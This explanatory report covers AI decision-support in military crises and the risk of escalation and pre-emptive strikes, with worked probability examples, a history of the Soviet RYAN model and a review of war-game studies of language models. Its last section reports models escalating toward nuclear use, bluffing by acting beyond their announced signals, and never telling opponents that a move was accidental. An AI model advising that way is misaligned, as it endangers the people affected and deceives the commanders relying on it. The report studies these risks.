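# AI Advice to Military Commanders and the Risk of Escalation or Pre-emptive Attack

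## What military decision-support systems do and how conflicts escalate

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have used such software for decades, at first mostly for calculations with known inputs, such as an aircraft's range given its fuel and speed. Newer versions learn patterns from large amounts of data, and commanders can use them to sort intelligence, estimate what an enemy will do next and compare plans of attack. In a crisis between states, such advice could lead a commander to widen the conflict or strike first when waiting would have been wiser.

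Suppose that two states are three days into a confrontation at sea. A commander's display shows an 80 per cent probability of an enemy missile attack within six hours. It also ranks three options, and the first is a strike on the enemy's launchers before they fire. The display does not show which reports raised the figure, how the software treated the chance that the enemy is only exercising, or what it counted as a drawback when it ranked the options. The commander can accept the advice, reject it or ask for more time, but the launchers may move while the staff checks. Armed forces have built or tested software for each part of this scenario.

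### Describing, predicting and recommending

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by what they do with data. Some collect, organise and present it. Others use past patterns to estimate what may happen and how likely it is. Others recommend a course of action. One product may do all three.

A system that describes a situation might label a vehicle in drone video as an armoured fighting vehicle. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to do this kind of work. In December 2021, US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in Asia and the Pacific, showed a visiting Pentagon official a predictive tool. It used data since early 2020 to calculate "strategic friction" between the United States and China and forecast whether a given American action would provoke an outsized Chinese reaction. The tool was meant to prevent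 escalation; Rappler reported at the time that its purpose was to keep the United States from upsetting China by accident.

Some forecasts deserve much more trust than others. Software can use physics to predict where a missile will land, but it can't predict an enemy's actions that way. Probasco and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) that there are neither accurate models of human behaviour nor directly observed data on it. Data about war is also scarce, so the software has little to learn from. A display may still show both kinds of forecast in the same format, each with a percentage.

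The US Air Force has tested the recommending function in a series of experiments called DASH. In DASH-2, which involved planning strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, though Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of their plans would have worked. In DASH-3, according to Nellis Air Force Base, the machines generated plans in under a minute and the best tools reached 97 per cent viability, whereas people took around 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. This comparison somewhat favours the machines because the 97 per cent figure is only for the best tools. The plans took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. These factors mostly bear on whether a strike would succeed, so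 a plan can score well on viability even if an opponent would see the strike as escalatory.

A decision-support system can push a commander towards action without recommending anything. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, argued in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that the interface, formatting and wording may be enough to lead a decision-maker to an escalatory conclusion. They present this as a plausible risk and do not measure it. Skynet, an older programme run by the US National Security Agency, reportedly analysed metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network and gave high scores to people whose travel and contacts resembled a terrorist courier's. The scores did not recommend attacks, but according to the reports that Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed, they informed drone strikes, probably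 as one input among several.

In May 2024 China held military exercises around Taiwan shortly after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te, and governments in the region watched for signs of escalation. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, starts from that episode and argues that stability may depend on warnings not arriving faster than people can understand them. Software that detects a build-up sooner warns a commander earlier, but even if its count of ships and aircraft is accurate, earlier detection does not by itself help the commander tell whether the build-up is a drill.

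### Where the advice enters

Public debate about military AI has focused on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without human intervention once activated. A decision-support system only produces information, and a person has to act on it. The difference matters for policy because the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers the weapons but not the advice. It is less clear in the field, where forces are likely to use both together.

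The software's advice probably has much of its influence before it reaches a commander. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. These personnel also work most closely with the software.

*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, 2026) describes a hypothetical strike. The system takes in intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, then gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to hit it. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, this time allowing only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, which the system flags. The commander and a military lawyer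 then weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians. The software works well in this example, but the commander becomes involved only after the analyst and the system have picked a target, proposed a weapon and defined the trade-off.

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Arthur Holland Michel writes that when one system merges steps that separate people used to carry out, the human role may shrink to approving or refusing a finished plan. In its observations on the report, the ICRC gives a sample output that goes straight from "85% confidence" that a vehicle is an enemy tank to a recommendation of long-range artillery. The person who receives this output has to make a single judgement about whether to trust the system, which is harder than any of the smaller judgements it replaced.

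There is little public information about political leaders' use of decision-support systems. Most reported systems, including Israel's Gospel and Lavender, support particular operations and battles, and as of September 2024 Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details of any use at the strategic level. Possible strategic uses include early warning and simulations of how an adversary would respond. Machine advice can also reach a president indirectly, through assessments that lower-level staff have used it to prepare. The number of people who then decide whether to give an order varies by country. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI note that in France, Russia and the United States the leader alone decides on a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective body to authorise one.

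### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. This closely follows the definition in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force. The definition is hard to apply because the line is a matter of perception, and the two sides may draw it in different places. A small raid on a sensitive site may count as escalation even when more bombing of a familiar kind does not.

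Deliberate escalation occurs when a state knowingly crosses a threshold in a conflict, hoping to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British war economy. The plan failed because Britain fought on and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state deliberately takes an action without realizing that it crosses an opponent's red line. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. Decision-makers had dismissed the possibility that China might intervene, but China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work on Chinese records suggested that the red line was the 38th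 parallel, far to the south. Scholars needed decades and access to those records to find it, so software working from a few days of crisis data is unlikely to identify such a line.

Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities. The example also shows how the mechanisms can combine, since a mistake led both sides to order deliberate attacks.

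Hoffman and Kim, in a 2023 policy brief for CSET, describe how AI failures could contribute to each mechanism. An operation that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's AI, may accidentally escalate a conflict by causing unforeseen failures that spread. A badly trained or insecure system may give leaders false information, leading them to cross a threshold for escalation without knowing it. A state that discovers tampering with its own AI may begin to doubt that its forces would work or survive, and choose to escalate while it still can.

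If the commander in the naval confrontation ordered the strike, the escalation would be deliberate, even if the commander was acting on a false belief. Deterrence is the usual remedy for deliberate escalation, but it is hard to apply here. It works by making an attack look worse than holding back, and a commander who thinks the enemy will fire within hours anyway sees little to gain from holding back.

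A pre-emptive attack is a first strike that a state makes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. In a preventive attack, the threat is more distant, but the attacker would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the balance of forces to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility was preventive. Official language has sometimes blurred the two, as when the US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both. Under international law, a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not. A machine's estimate that an attack is imminent therefore bears on whether a strike is lawful as well as whether it is wise.

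The case for pre-emption depends on how certain the enemy attack is and how much the state would gain by striking first. That gain depends on political as well as military results. In October 1973 Israel decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt because the expected political damage outweighed the considerable military advantage of going first. Software that ranked options by military outcome alone would have ignored that damage.

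### Opacity, automation bias and algorithm aversion

A system is opaque when its user cannot find out why it produced a given output. Older decision aids follow rules that people wrote, and always give the same output for the same input. A machine-learning system derives its rules from training data, and the ICRC notes that the assumptions in such systems become harder to present to the user as the systems grow more complex.

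Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People show it when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and also when they miss something because a warning system did not flag it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. In a crisis, a commander could dismiss a true warning or a sound estimate that the enemy is only conducting an exercise.

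In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects both too much trust in AI and too little, at different times. Early in a technology's life, people tend to overestimate how well it works and stop looking for its errors. Later, it may improve faster than its reputation, creating what Horowitz calls "trust gaps". The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a system's advice about as often as its accuracy justifies.

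### The risk as a chain of conditions

For machine advice to cause an escalation that people would otherwise have avoided, several things have to go wrong together:

- The advice is wrong or too aggressive.
- Its flaw is not visible to the people using it.
- The commander follows it.
- No later check stops the action.

Researchers can test each of these conditions separately, and for now they mostly have to. Horowitz judges that the integration of AI into the nuclear domain is still too early to assess its effect on stability empirically.

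The overall risk is the probability of bad advice, multiplied by the probability of each further failure given the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in ten is bad, and that each of the three safeguards (noticing the flaw, declining the advice, stopping the action later) fails half the time. Then about 1.3 per cent of recommendations end in a needless escalation. If time pressure raises each failure rate to 90 per cent, the figure is 7.3 per cent, nearly six times as high, even though the software has not changed. Time pressure is likely to weaken all three safeguards together, because it makes flaws harder to spot, advice more tempting to follow and checks shorter. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI point out that even users who know exactly how a system works may lack the time to assess its output.

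The best-known case in which a person broke the chain dates from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely showed an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, trusted his own judgement over the warning and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Oko did not use machine learning, and one case is little evidence of how often other officers would do the same. Developers of an AI version would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Horowitz warns that states which came to trust such software completely might cut the number of watch officers or take them out of the process, leaving nobody to question a false alarm as Petrov did.

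## How a system arrives at a recommendation to strike first

In the naval confrontation described earlier, the commander's display showed an 80 per cent probability of attack and ranked a strike on the enemy's launchers first. A system can produce that advice in four steps. It takes in sensor readings and intelligence reports, estimates how likely an attack is, applies the values its designers or users assigned to each outcome, and ranks the options by their expected results. The commander sees only the output, but a doubtful assumption at any step can change which option comes first.

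Not every system calculates this way. Some only estimate the probability of an attack and leave people to weigh the possible losses. Others rank plans only by whether they would work, and a large language model may recommend a strike without computing a probability or a loss. Still, any recommendation to strike first implies some view of how likely the attack is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers and simple arithmetic to show how much can depend on those views.

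### From an alert to a probability

Suppose that every six hours, software combines inputs such as radar tracks, satellite images of launchers leaving their base, intercepted messages and reports from agents. It raises an alert when they resemble preparations for an attack. It does so before 99 per cent of real attacks, and gives a false alarm in one out of every 1,000 six-hour periods when no attack is coming.

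An alert from this system does not mean that an attack is 99 per cent likely. The 99 per cent is the chance of an alert if an attack is coming, whereas the commander needs the chance of an attack if there is an alert. That also depends on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alert. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

P(attack, given an alert) = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

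The table applies the rule to a million six-hour periods.

| Base rate | True alerts | False alarms | Chance that an alert means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | about 990 | 91% |

In the first row, an attack follows 100 of the million periods, and the system detects 99 of those attacks. It also gives about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 periods, so only about one alert in eleven is real. The equipment works equally well in all three rows.

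Nobody can look up the base rate for a first missile strike in a naval standoff. It is presumably higher three days into a confrontation than in a quiet month, but analysts who agree on that could still disagree by a factor of ten in either direction. A displayed probability of 50% may therefore be anywhere from 9% to 91%, depending on which base rate is assumed, and the commander has not seen that assumption.

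More evidence helps only if it is independent. In this example, each alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a second alert from an independent system would raise the probability from 9 to 99 per cent. But if both systems rely on the same faulty radar, the second alert adds almost nothing. Software that treated the two alerts as independent would still report a 99 per cent probability of attack because of a single radar fault.

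### From a probability to a recommendation

Now suppose that the commander can either wait or strike, and that p is the probability of an enemy attack. Three losses matter:

- A is the loss if the commander waits and the enemy attacks.
- B is the loss if the commander strikes first and the enemy really was about to attack.
- C is the loss if the commander strikes first and no attack was coming, which means an unnecessary war.

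If the commander waits and no attack comes, the loss is zero. The expected loss from waiting is then pA, and the expected loss from striking is pB + (1 − p)C. Striking looks better when

pB + (1 − p)C < pA

Collecting the terms in p gives C < p(C + A − B), so the threshold for striking first is

p* = C / (C + A − B)

The difference A − B is the loss the commander avoids by striking first when an attack is really coming. If it is zero, the threshold is 1, so no estimate short of certainty favours a strike.

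Suppose the system assigns a loss of 100 to waiting and being attacked (A), 60 to striking first when the enemy was going to attack (B), and 60 to striking first when it was not (C). These values treat an unnecessary war as being as bad as one that was coming anyway, and the system recommends striking only if the probability of attack is above 0.6. Someone who sets C at 20 instead, which lowers the threshold to 0.33, may be assuming that an unprepared enemy would do little damage in return. At a 50 per cent probability of attack, waiting has an expected loss of 50, while striking has an expected loss of 60 if C is 60 and 40 if C is 20. The system therefore recommends waiting with the first setting and striking with the second, although the sensors, the alert and the probability are the same. The value of C may not appear on the screen.

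The choice of C also determines how high the base rate must be for a single alert to lead to a strike recommendation. With C at 60, an alert from the software in the earlier example is enough if the base rate is above about 1 in 660. With C at 20, the base rate only has to be above about 1 in 2,000. An analyst could not tell from any record of past crises whether the base rate in the present one is above or below these figures.

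The values matter less at higher probabilities. With A and B as before, an estimate of 80 per cent favours a strike unless C is above 160. A commander shown that estimate should therefore worry mainly about whether it is accurate.

The threshold also falls when striking first prevents more losses. If the commander's ships are easy to sink in port, or a new weapon can destroy most of the enemy's launchers, B might be 20 instead of 60. With C at 60, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.43. Evidence that justified waiting last year would then justify a strike, even though the enemy has done nothing new.

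Giving the system only two options can also distort the result, because it will never recommend an option it was not programmed to consider. Suppose the commander could instead disperse the ships, at a loss of 70 if the attack comes and 2 if it does not. At a 50 per cent probability of attack, the expected loss is 36, which is lower than for waiting or for striking under either setting.

Weighing probabilities against losses does not always favour attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, used similar reasoning to argue for restraint. The board was reviewing how American analysts had read Soviet talk of war in the early 1980s, which they had concluded was propaganda. It wanted such estimates to give each interpretation two weights, one for its probability and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, propaganda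 might reasonably have seemed the most likely explanation, but wrongly dismissing real Soviet fear was the more dangerous mistake, since the United States might then hold exercises or move forces in ways that set off Soviet warning systems. The board's method also keeps the two judgements visible, which a ranked list of options does not.

### Why intentions are harder to predict than missile paths

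Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) helps identify which of these numbers a machine can supply. In a summary of their framework by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, a decision needs data, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgement about how to act in line with one's goals and values, and an action. Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that both may be scarcer in war than in business.

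In the strike calculation, p is a prediction, while A, B and C are judgements, because no number of satellite images can establish how bad an unnecessary war would be compared with a surprise attack. But p depends on the base rate, which someone also has to choose when there are few past cases, so a number that the display presents as a prediction can contain a good deal of judgement.

Predicting an enemy attack is also difficult because it requires judging the enemy's intentions. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, citing Goldfarb and Lindsay, distinguish puzzles, which AI can help solve by combining data, from mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions or resolve. No sensor can track an intention the way radar tracks a missile in flight. The enemy's leader may not have decided yet, in which case there is no decision to detect, and the choice may depend on what the commander's own side does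 in the next hour.

Some uncertainty would remain even with excellent information. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a coin toss. Enough tosses will show that a coin lands heads half the time, but they won't help anyone predict the next one. An opponent who is trying to be unpredictable is harder still to anticipate, and the paper likens predicting where enemy forces will move to guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors.

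Preparations for defence can also look like preparations for attack. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, Soviet forces flew nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. They also suspended nearly all flights, probably to have more aircraft ready. Six years later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board studied these moves using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, which was more evidence than software monitoring the same airfields in real time would have had. The board still could not say whether the Soviet forces had been preparing a surprise attack or only making sure that they could retaliate.

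Hoffman and Kim's CSET brief recommended using AI for narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intent. The case for this is strong where a machine has little data to learn from, but people do not necessarily do the job well. In two estimates in 1984, American analysts stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, while admitting that they had poor information about the leadership's thinking. The board considered their confidence unjustified. People can at least notice that a situation is new and ask for another explanation, although these analysts apparently did too little of either.

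### Scarce data, unfamiliar conditions and deception

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would need to run it on about 300 attacks without a miss. They would have to simulate these attacks, because there are no real nuclear attacks to use. Probasco and colleagues point out that simulated data is only as good as the understanding behind it. Engineers can check a simulated missile against test flights, but they have no equivalent test for a simulated government deciding whether to go to war.

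Good prediction can take a lot of data. Weather forecasters have long records of local weather and understand the physics, but their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. For political events such as uprisings, Probasco and colleagues count at most hundreds of past cases. They also cite a research review that found few military models without a basis in physics had ever been adequately validated.

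They suggest a change of wording that would make thin data easier to spot. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", a display could state that unrest followed in 90 per cent of the cases where analysts had seen the same indicators. This wording prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were. For a nuclear first strike the answer would be zero, so the display could not honestly give a percentage. For conventional surprise attacks it would be a handful, from different countries and decades.

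A false alarm rate measured over the many days without an attack may not hold in a crisis, because most of those days are ordinary. Machine-learning systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. In 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to go wrong as the pandemic changed people's habits. Military routines also change in a crisis. Ships sail early, units cancel leave, headquarters send more messages, and aircraft move to other bases, all of which may happen without any plan to attack.

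Suppose that in a crisis the system's false alarm rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With a base rate of 1 in 100, an alert now means a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 91 per cent. If the software still uses its peacetime false alarm rate, the display will still show 91 per cent. The crisis has probably raised the base rate as well, so the true chance could be above or below 91 per cent, and the system has no data from past crises to correct its estimate.

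Deception makes matters worse. An enemy that knows which signs the software detects can hide them or make them so common that they mean little. Exercises are a traditional cover, and in 1968 the Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact manoeuvres to bring troops into Czechoslovakia before crushing the Prague Spring. An enemy can also bluff by loading missiles in plain view to win a concession, and a system trained to recognise loaded missiles would report that an attack was being prepared.

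A deception may cause alarm that the deceivers did not intend. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quoted an FBI observation about double agents who worked for the United States while Soviet intelligence believed they were its own spies. Their American controllers had given them material on military programmes and strategies to pass on. According to the FBI, some of it could be read as showing that the United States was able to strike first and intended to. The board did not establish how Soviet intelligence had read it.

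### RYAN, the KGB's attempt to calculate the danger

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack with a computer model and a worldwide intelligence effort. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Some documents call it VRYAN, where the V stands for "surprise". The fullest American account is the board's 1990 review. It remained secret until Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) posted a partly blacked-out copy for the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that presses for the release of government records.

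According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began developing a model in the 1970s to measure the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. It did so because its analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. The model held about 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic factors, reportedly those that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. A staff of around 200 entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

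The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts thought their country would be safe at 60 but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly redacted passage mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling that low. However, the board found no sign that the model was linked to military plans or that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had prepared for such a result.

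The people who built the programme assumed that American strength would lead to an American attack. The score could fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if Washington's intentions had not changed. A drop in currency reserves, for instance, might in principle have moved the Soviet Union closer to the danger level. The weights may also have been out of date, since the factors that had decided a long industrial war would not necessarily decide whether a government risked a nuclear one.

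Soviet doctrine made a low score more alarming because it held that the side which launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. In the terms used above, the Soviet Union believed that A − B was large. American simulations that the board used to approximate the Soviet view suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Leaders who accept figures like these need less evidence of an attack before a first strike looks reasonable. The board also suspected that a computer model especially appealed to the men in charge, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

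#### How the collection requirements shaped the reports

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a major conference of the service that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made early warning of such a strike the KGB's top priority. Stations abroad received lists of signs to look for, including the movements of the president's airborne headquarters and the flow of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. The London station was told to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

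According to the board, none of the London officers who worked on these political reports believed that an attack was near. They sent alarming material anyway because Moscow wanted it. In March 1984 the station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, and reported it to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked as strategically important. A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC broadcast. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters singled out that report for praise.

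The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded reports and the reports made them more worried. Bayes' rule shows why such reports deserved little weight. Suppose a blood drive takes place somewhere in Britain in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 80 per cent of ordinary weeks. A report of one then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.125, but twenty signs of this strength, counted as if they were independent, would multiply the odds by more than ten. A week without any blood drive should halve the odds, enough to cancel about six of the positive reports.

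From February 1983, Moscow required stations to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. The London station often failed to send these reports and needed reminders, so Moscow presumably received striking items more reliably than news that nothing had changed. The reports arrived with little context and, as was customary in the KGB, without specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that an item marked as strategic had come from a newspaper. Any analyst or computer that received such reports would have overestimated the danger, even if its calculations were correct.

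#### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about how much RYAN influenced Soviet leaders, and the board itself said its effect on the Politburo was "not clear". One of the strongest claims comes from a commentator who warned that computer models brought the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war. War on the Rocks (2021) cited that warning in an article arguing against the war-scare account.

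The main challenge comes from the historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives from the Soviet Union's former allies. Miles found that RYAN was still a research project during Able Archer. Intelligence officials were arguing about which indicators to include, and they did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German counterparts that the central decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time". Miles concludes that Soviet leaders would not have trusted RYAN as grounds for a pre-emptive strike, and finds no evidence that they considered one during Able Archer.

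Miles also questions how many independent witnesses there are. Much of the case for a near-catastrophe goes back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. In a 1997 study for the CIA, Benjamin Fischer judged that Soviet fear was probably genuine, but Miles points out that Fischer relied on Gordievsky's published testimony for the Soviet response to Able Archer. Several books do the same, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, just as two alerts from one radar are.

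The two accounts may partly describe different things. According to the board's review, the balance-of-power model predates the hunt for signs of attack, which the KGB added in 1981. Most of Miles's documents concern the later effort to analyse those signs by computer. A monthly score could still have been reaching the Politburo in 1983, even though the indicator list was unfinished. However, Miles's sources come from inside the Warsaw Pact, while the board relied largely on Western intelligence and defectors. The National Security Archive (2018) identified the shortage of Soviet documents as a key problem in studying the episode, and the KGB's files remain largely closed.

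Even Andropov's view is hard to determine. Less than two months after warning the KGB conference of a possible first strike, he told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He may have exaggerated the danger to make his officers work harder, or reassured an ally about a danger he took seriously.

The present evidence favors Miles's narrow claim that RYAN did not bring the Soviet Union close to a first strike in November 1983. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, agrees that the Warsaw Pact documents show officials did not trust the system. He adds that Able Archer may have been a weak test of stability, because Soviet observers knew such exercises well and this one did not surprise them.

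According to both accounts, many intelligence officers doubted RYAN. Some of that doubt came from experience with unreliable machines. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, remarked that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks and that Soviet computers deserved the same suspicion. But the London station sent its reports anyway, and the cables that reached Moscow did not mention the officers' doubts.

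## What language models recommend in simulated crises

A large language model may recommend a strike without any explicit calculation, so researchers have to test it from the outside to learn which way its advice leans. They describe a crisis, let the model choose what to do, and count how often it escalates. The best-known result is that models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, but the study's figure counts some threats and accidents as use. Nuclear use was rare in another test, which included one of the same models.

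### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated the most. RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

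Only models played Rivera's game. The first version of *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario. This second game had no nuclear options. Some later reports conflate the two studies and suggest that models launched nuclear weapons where experts chose not to, but neither study tested that.

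Simple changes removed some of the escalation in Rivera's game. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They used Rivera's scoring, which runs from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original instructions, the average score was 6.37. When they asked the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, the average fell to 2.76 and the nuclear attacks, already rare, stopped. Making the model's output less random cut the average from 6.37 to 3.33. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the original average by only 8 per cent.

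Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model in one scenario, with ten runs for each change. Even with the best prompt, the countries escalated over the 14 days. The game did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a low escalation score could reflect either prudence or passivity. If adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 can more than halve the score, a staff officer who adds a different 50 words could presumably raise it, perhaps without noticing.

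### Payne's nuclear tournament

A much more elaborate study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play nuclear crises against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Alpha had more warheads and a cautious president, while Beta had a larger army and an unpredictable premier.

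On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal to announce and an action to take. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing their actions from a ladder of 30 steps that ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions.

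The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner, so a one-sided nuclear attack on the enemy's cities could count as a victory. In the strike calculation described earlier, this amounts to a low value for C, the loss from an unnecessary war.

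Payne also built in random accidents. Once a side had reached nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, each of its moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps higher than the side had chosen. Only that side learned that the move was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the prompts suggested that they consider doing so. The models tended to interpret each other's accidents as deliberate aggression.

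When little was at stake, with actions valued below 200, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, it went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall, and it went further than announced at low levels as well as high ones. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest step taken was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all moves. Escalation rarely made an opponent back down. Of the 28 moves valued at 450 or more that were followed by another turn, only four led the other side to de-escalate.

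#### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Payne uses the 95 per cent figure both for games in which the two sides engaged in nuclear signalling and for games with tactical nuclear use, which means strikes on military targets. The King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), mentions signalling in the headline, threats of nuclear strikes in the first sentence and tactical use in a quotation from Payne. Panda and Reddie write in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games, but this happened in every game.

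The two figures are compatible. There were 42 sides in the 21 games, and the results by model imply that 41 of them reached nuclear signalling and 32 reached tactical use. Since only one side did not signal, both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The 32 sides that reached tactical use could also have been spread over 20 games, so that at least one side reached it in 95 per cent of games. Nuclear use was therefore less common than signalling when counted by side, as the press release does in one sentence, but nearly universal when counted by game.

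However, this count of "tactical use" includes every action valued at 450 or more, including threats against cities (850) and preparations to attack them (950). A model that threatened to destroy a city without firing anything would therefore count as having used tactical weapons. Claude often chose 850, and once gave as a reason that the threat stayed "below actual nuclear use".

Payne's counts include escalation caused by accidents, and Payne does not give a count without them. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two of its games (14 per cent), both times because of an accident, once from 950 and once from 725. By the same rule, a nuclear threat valued at 350 counts as nuclear use if an accident raises it by a single step. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

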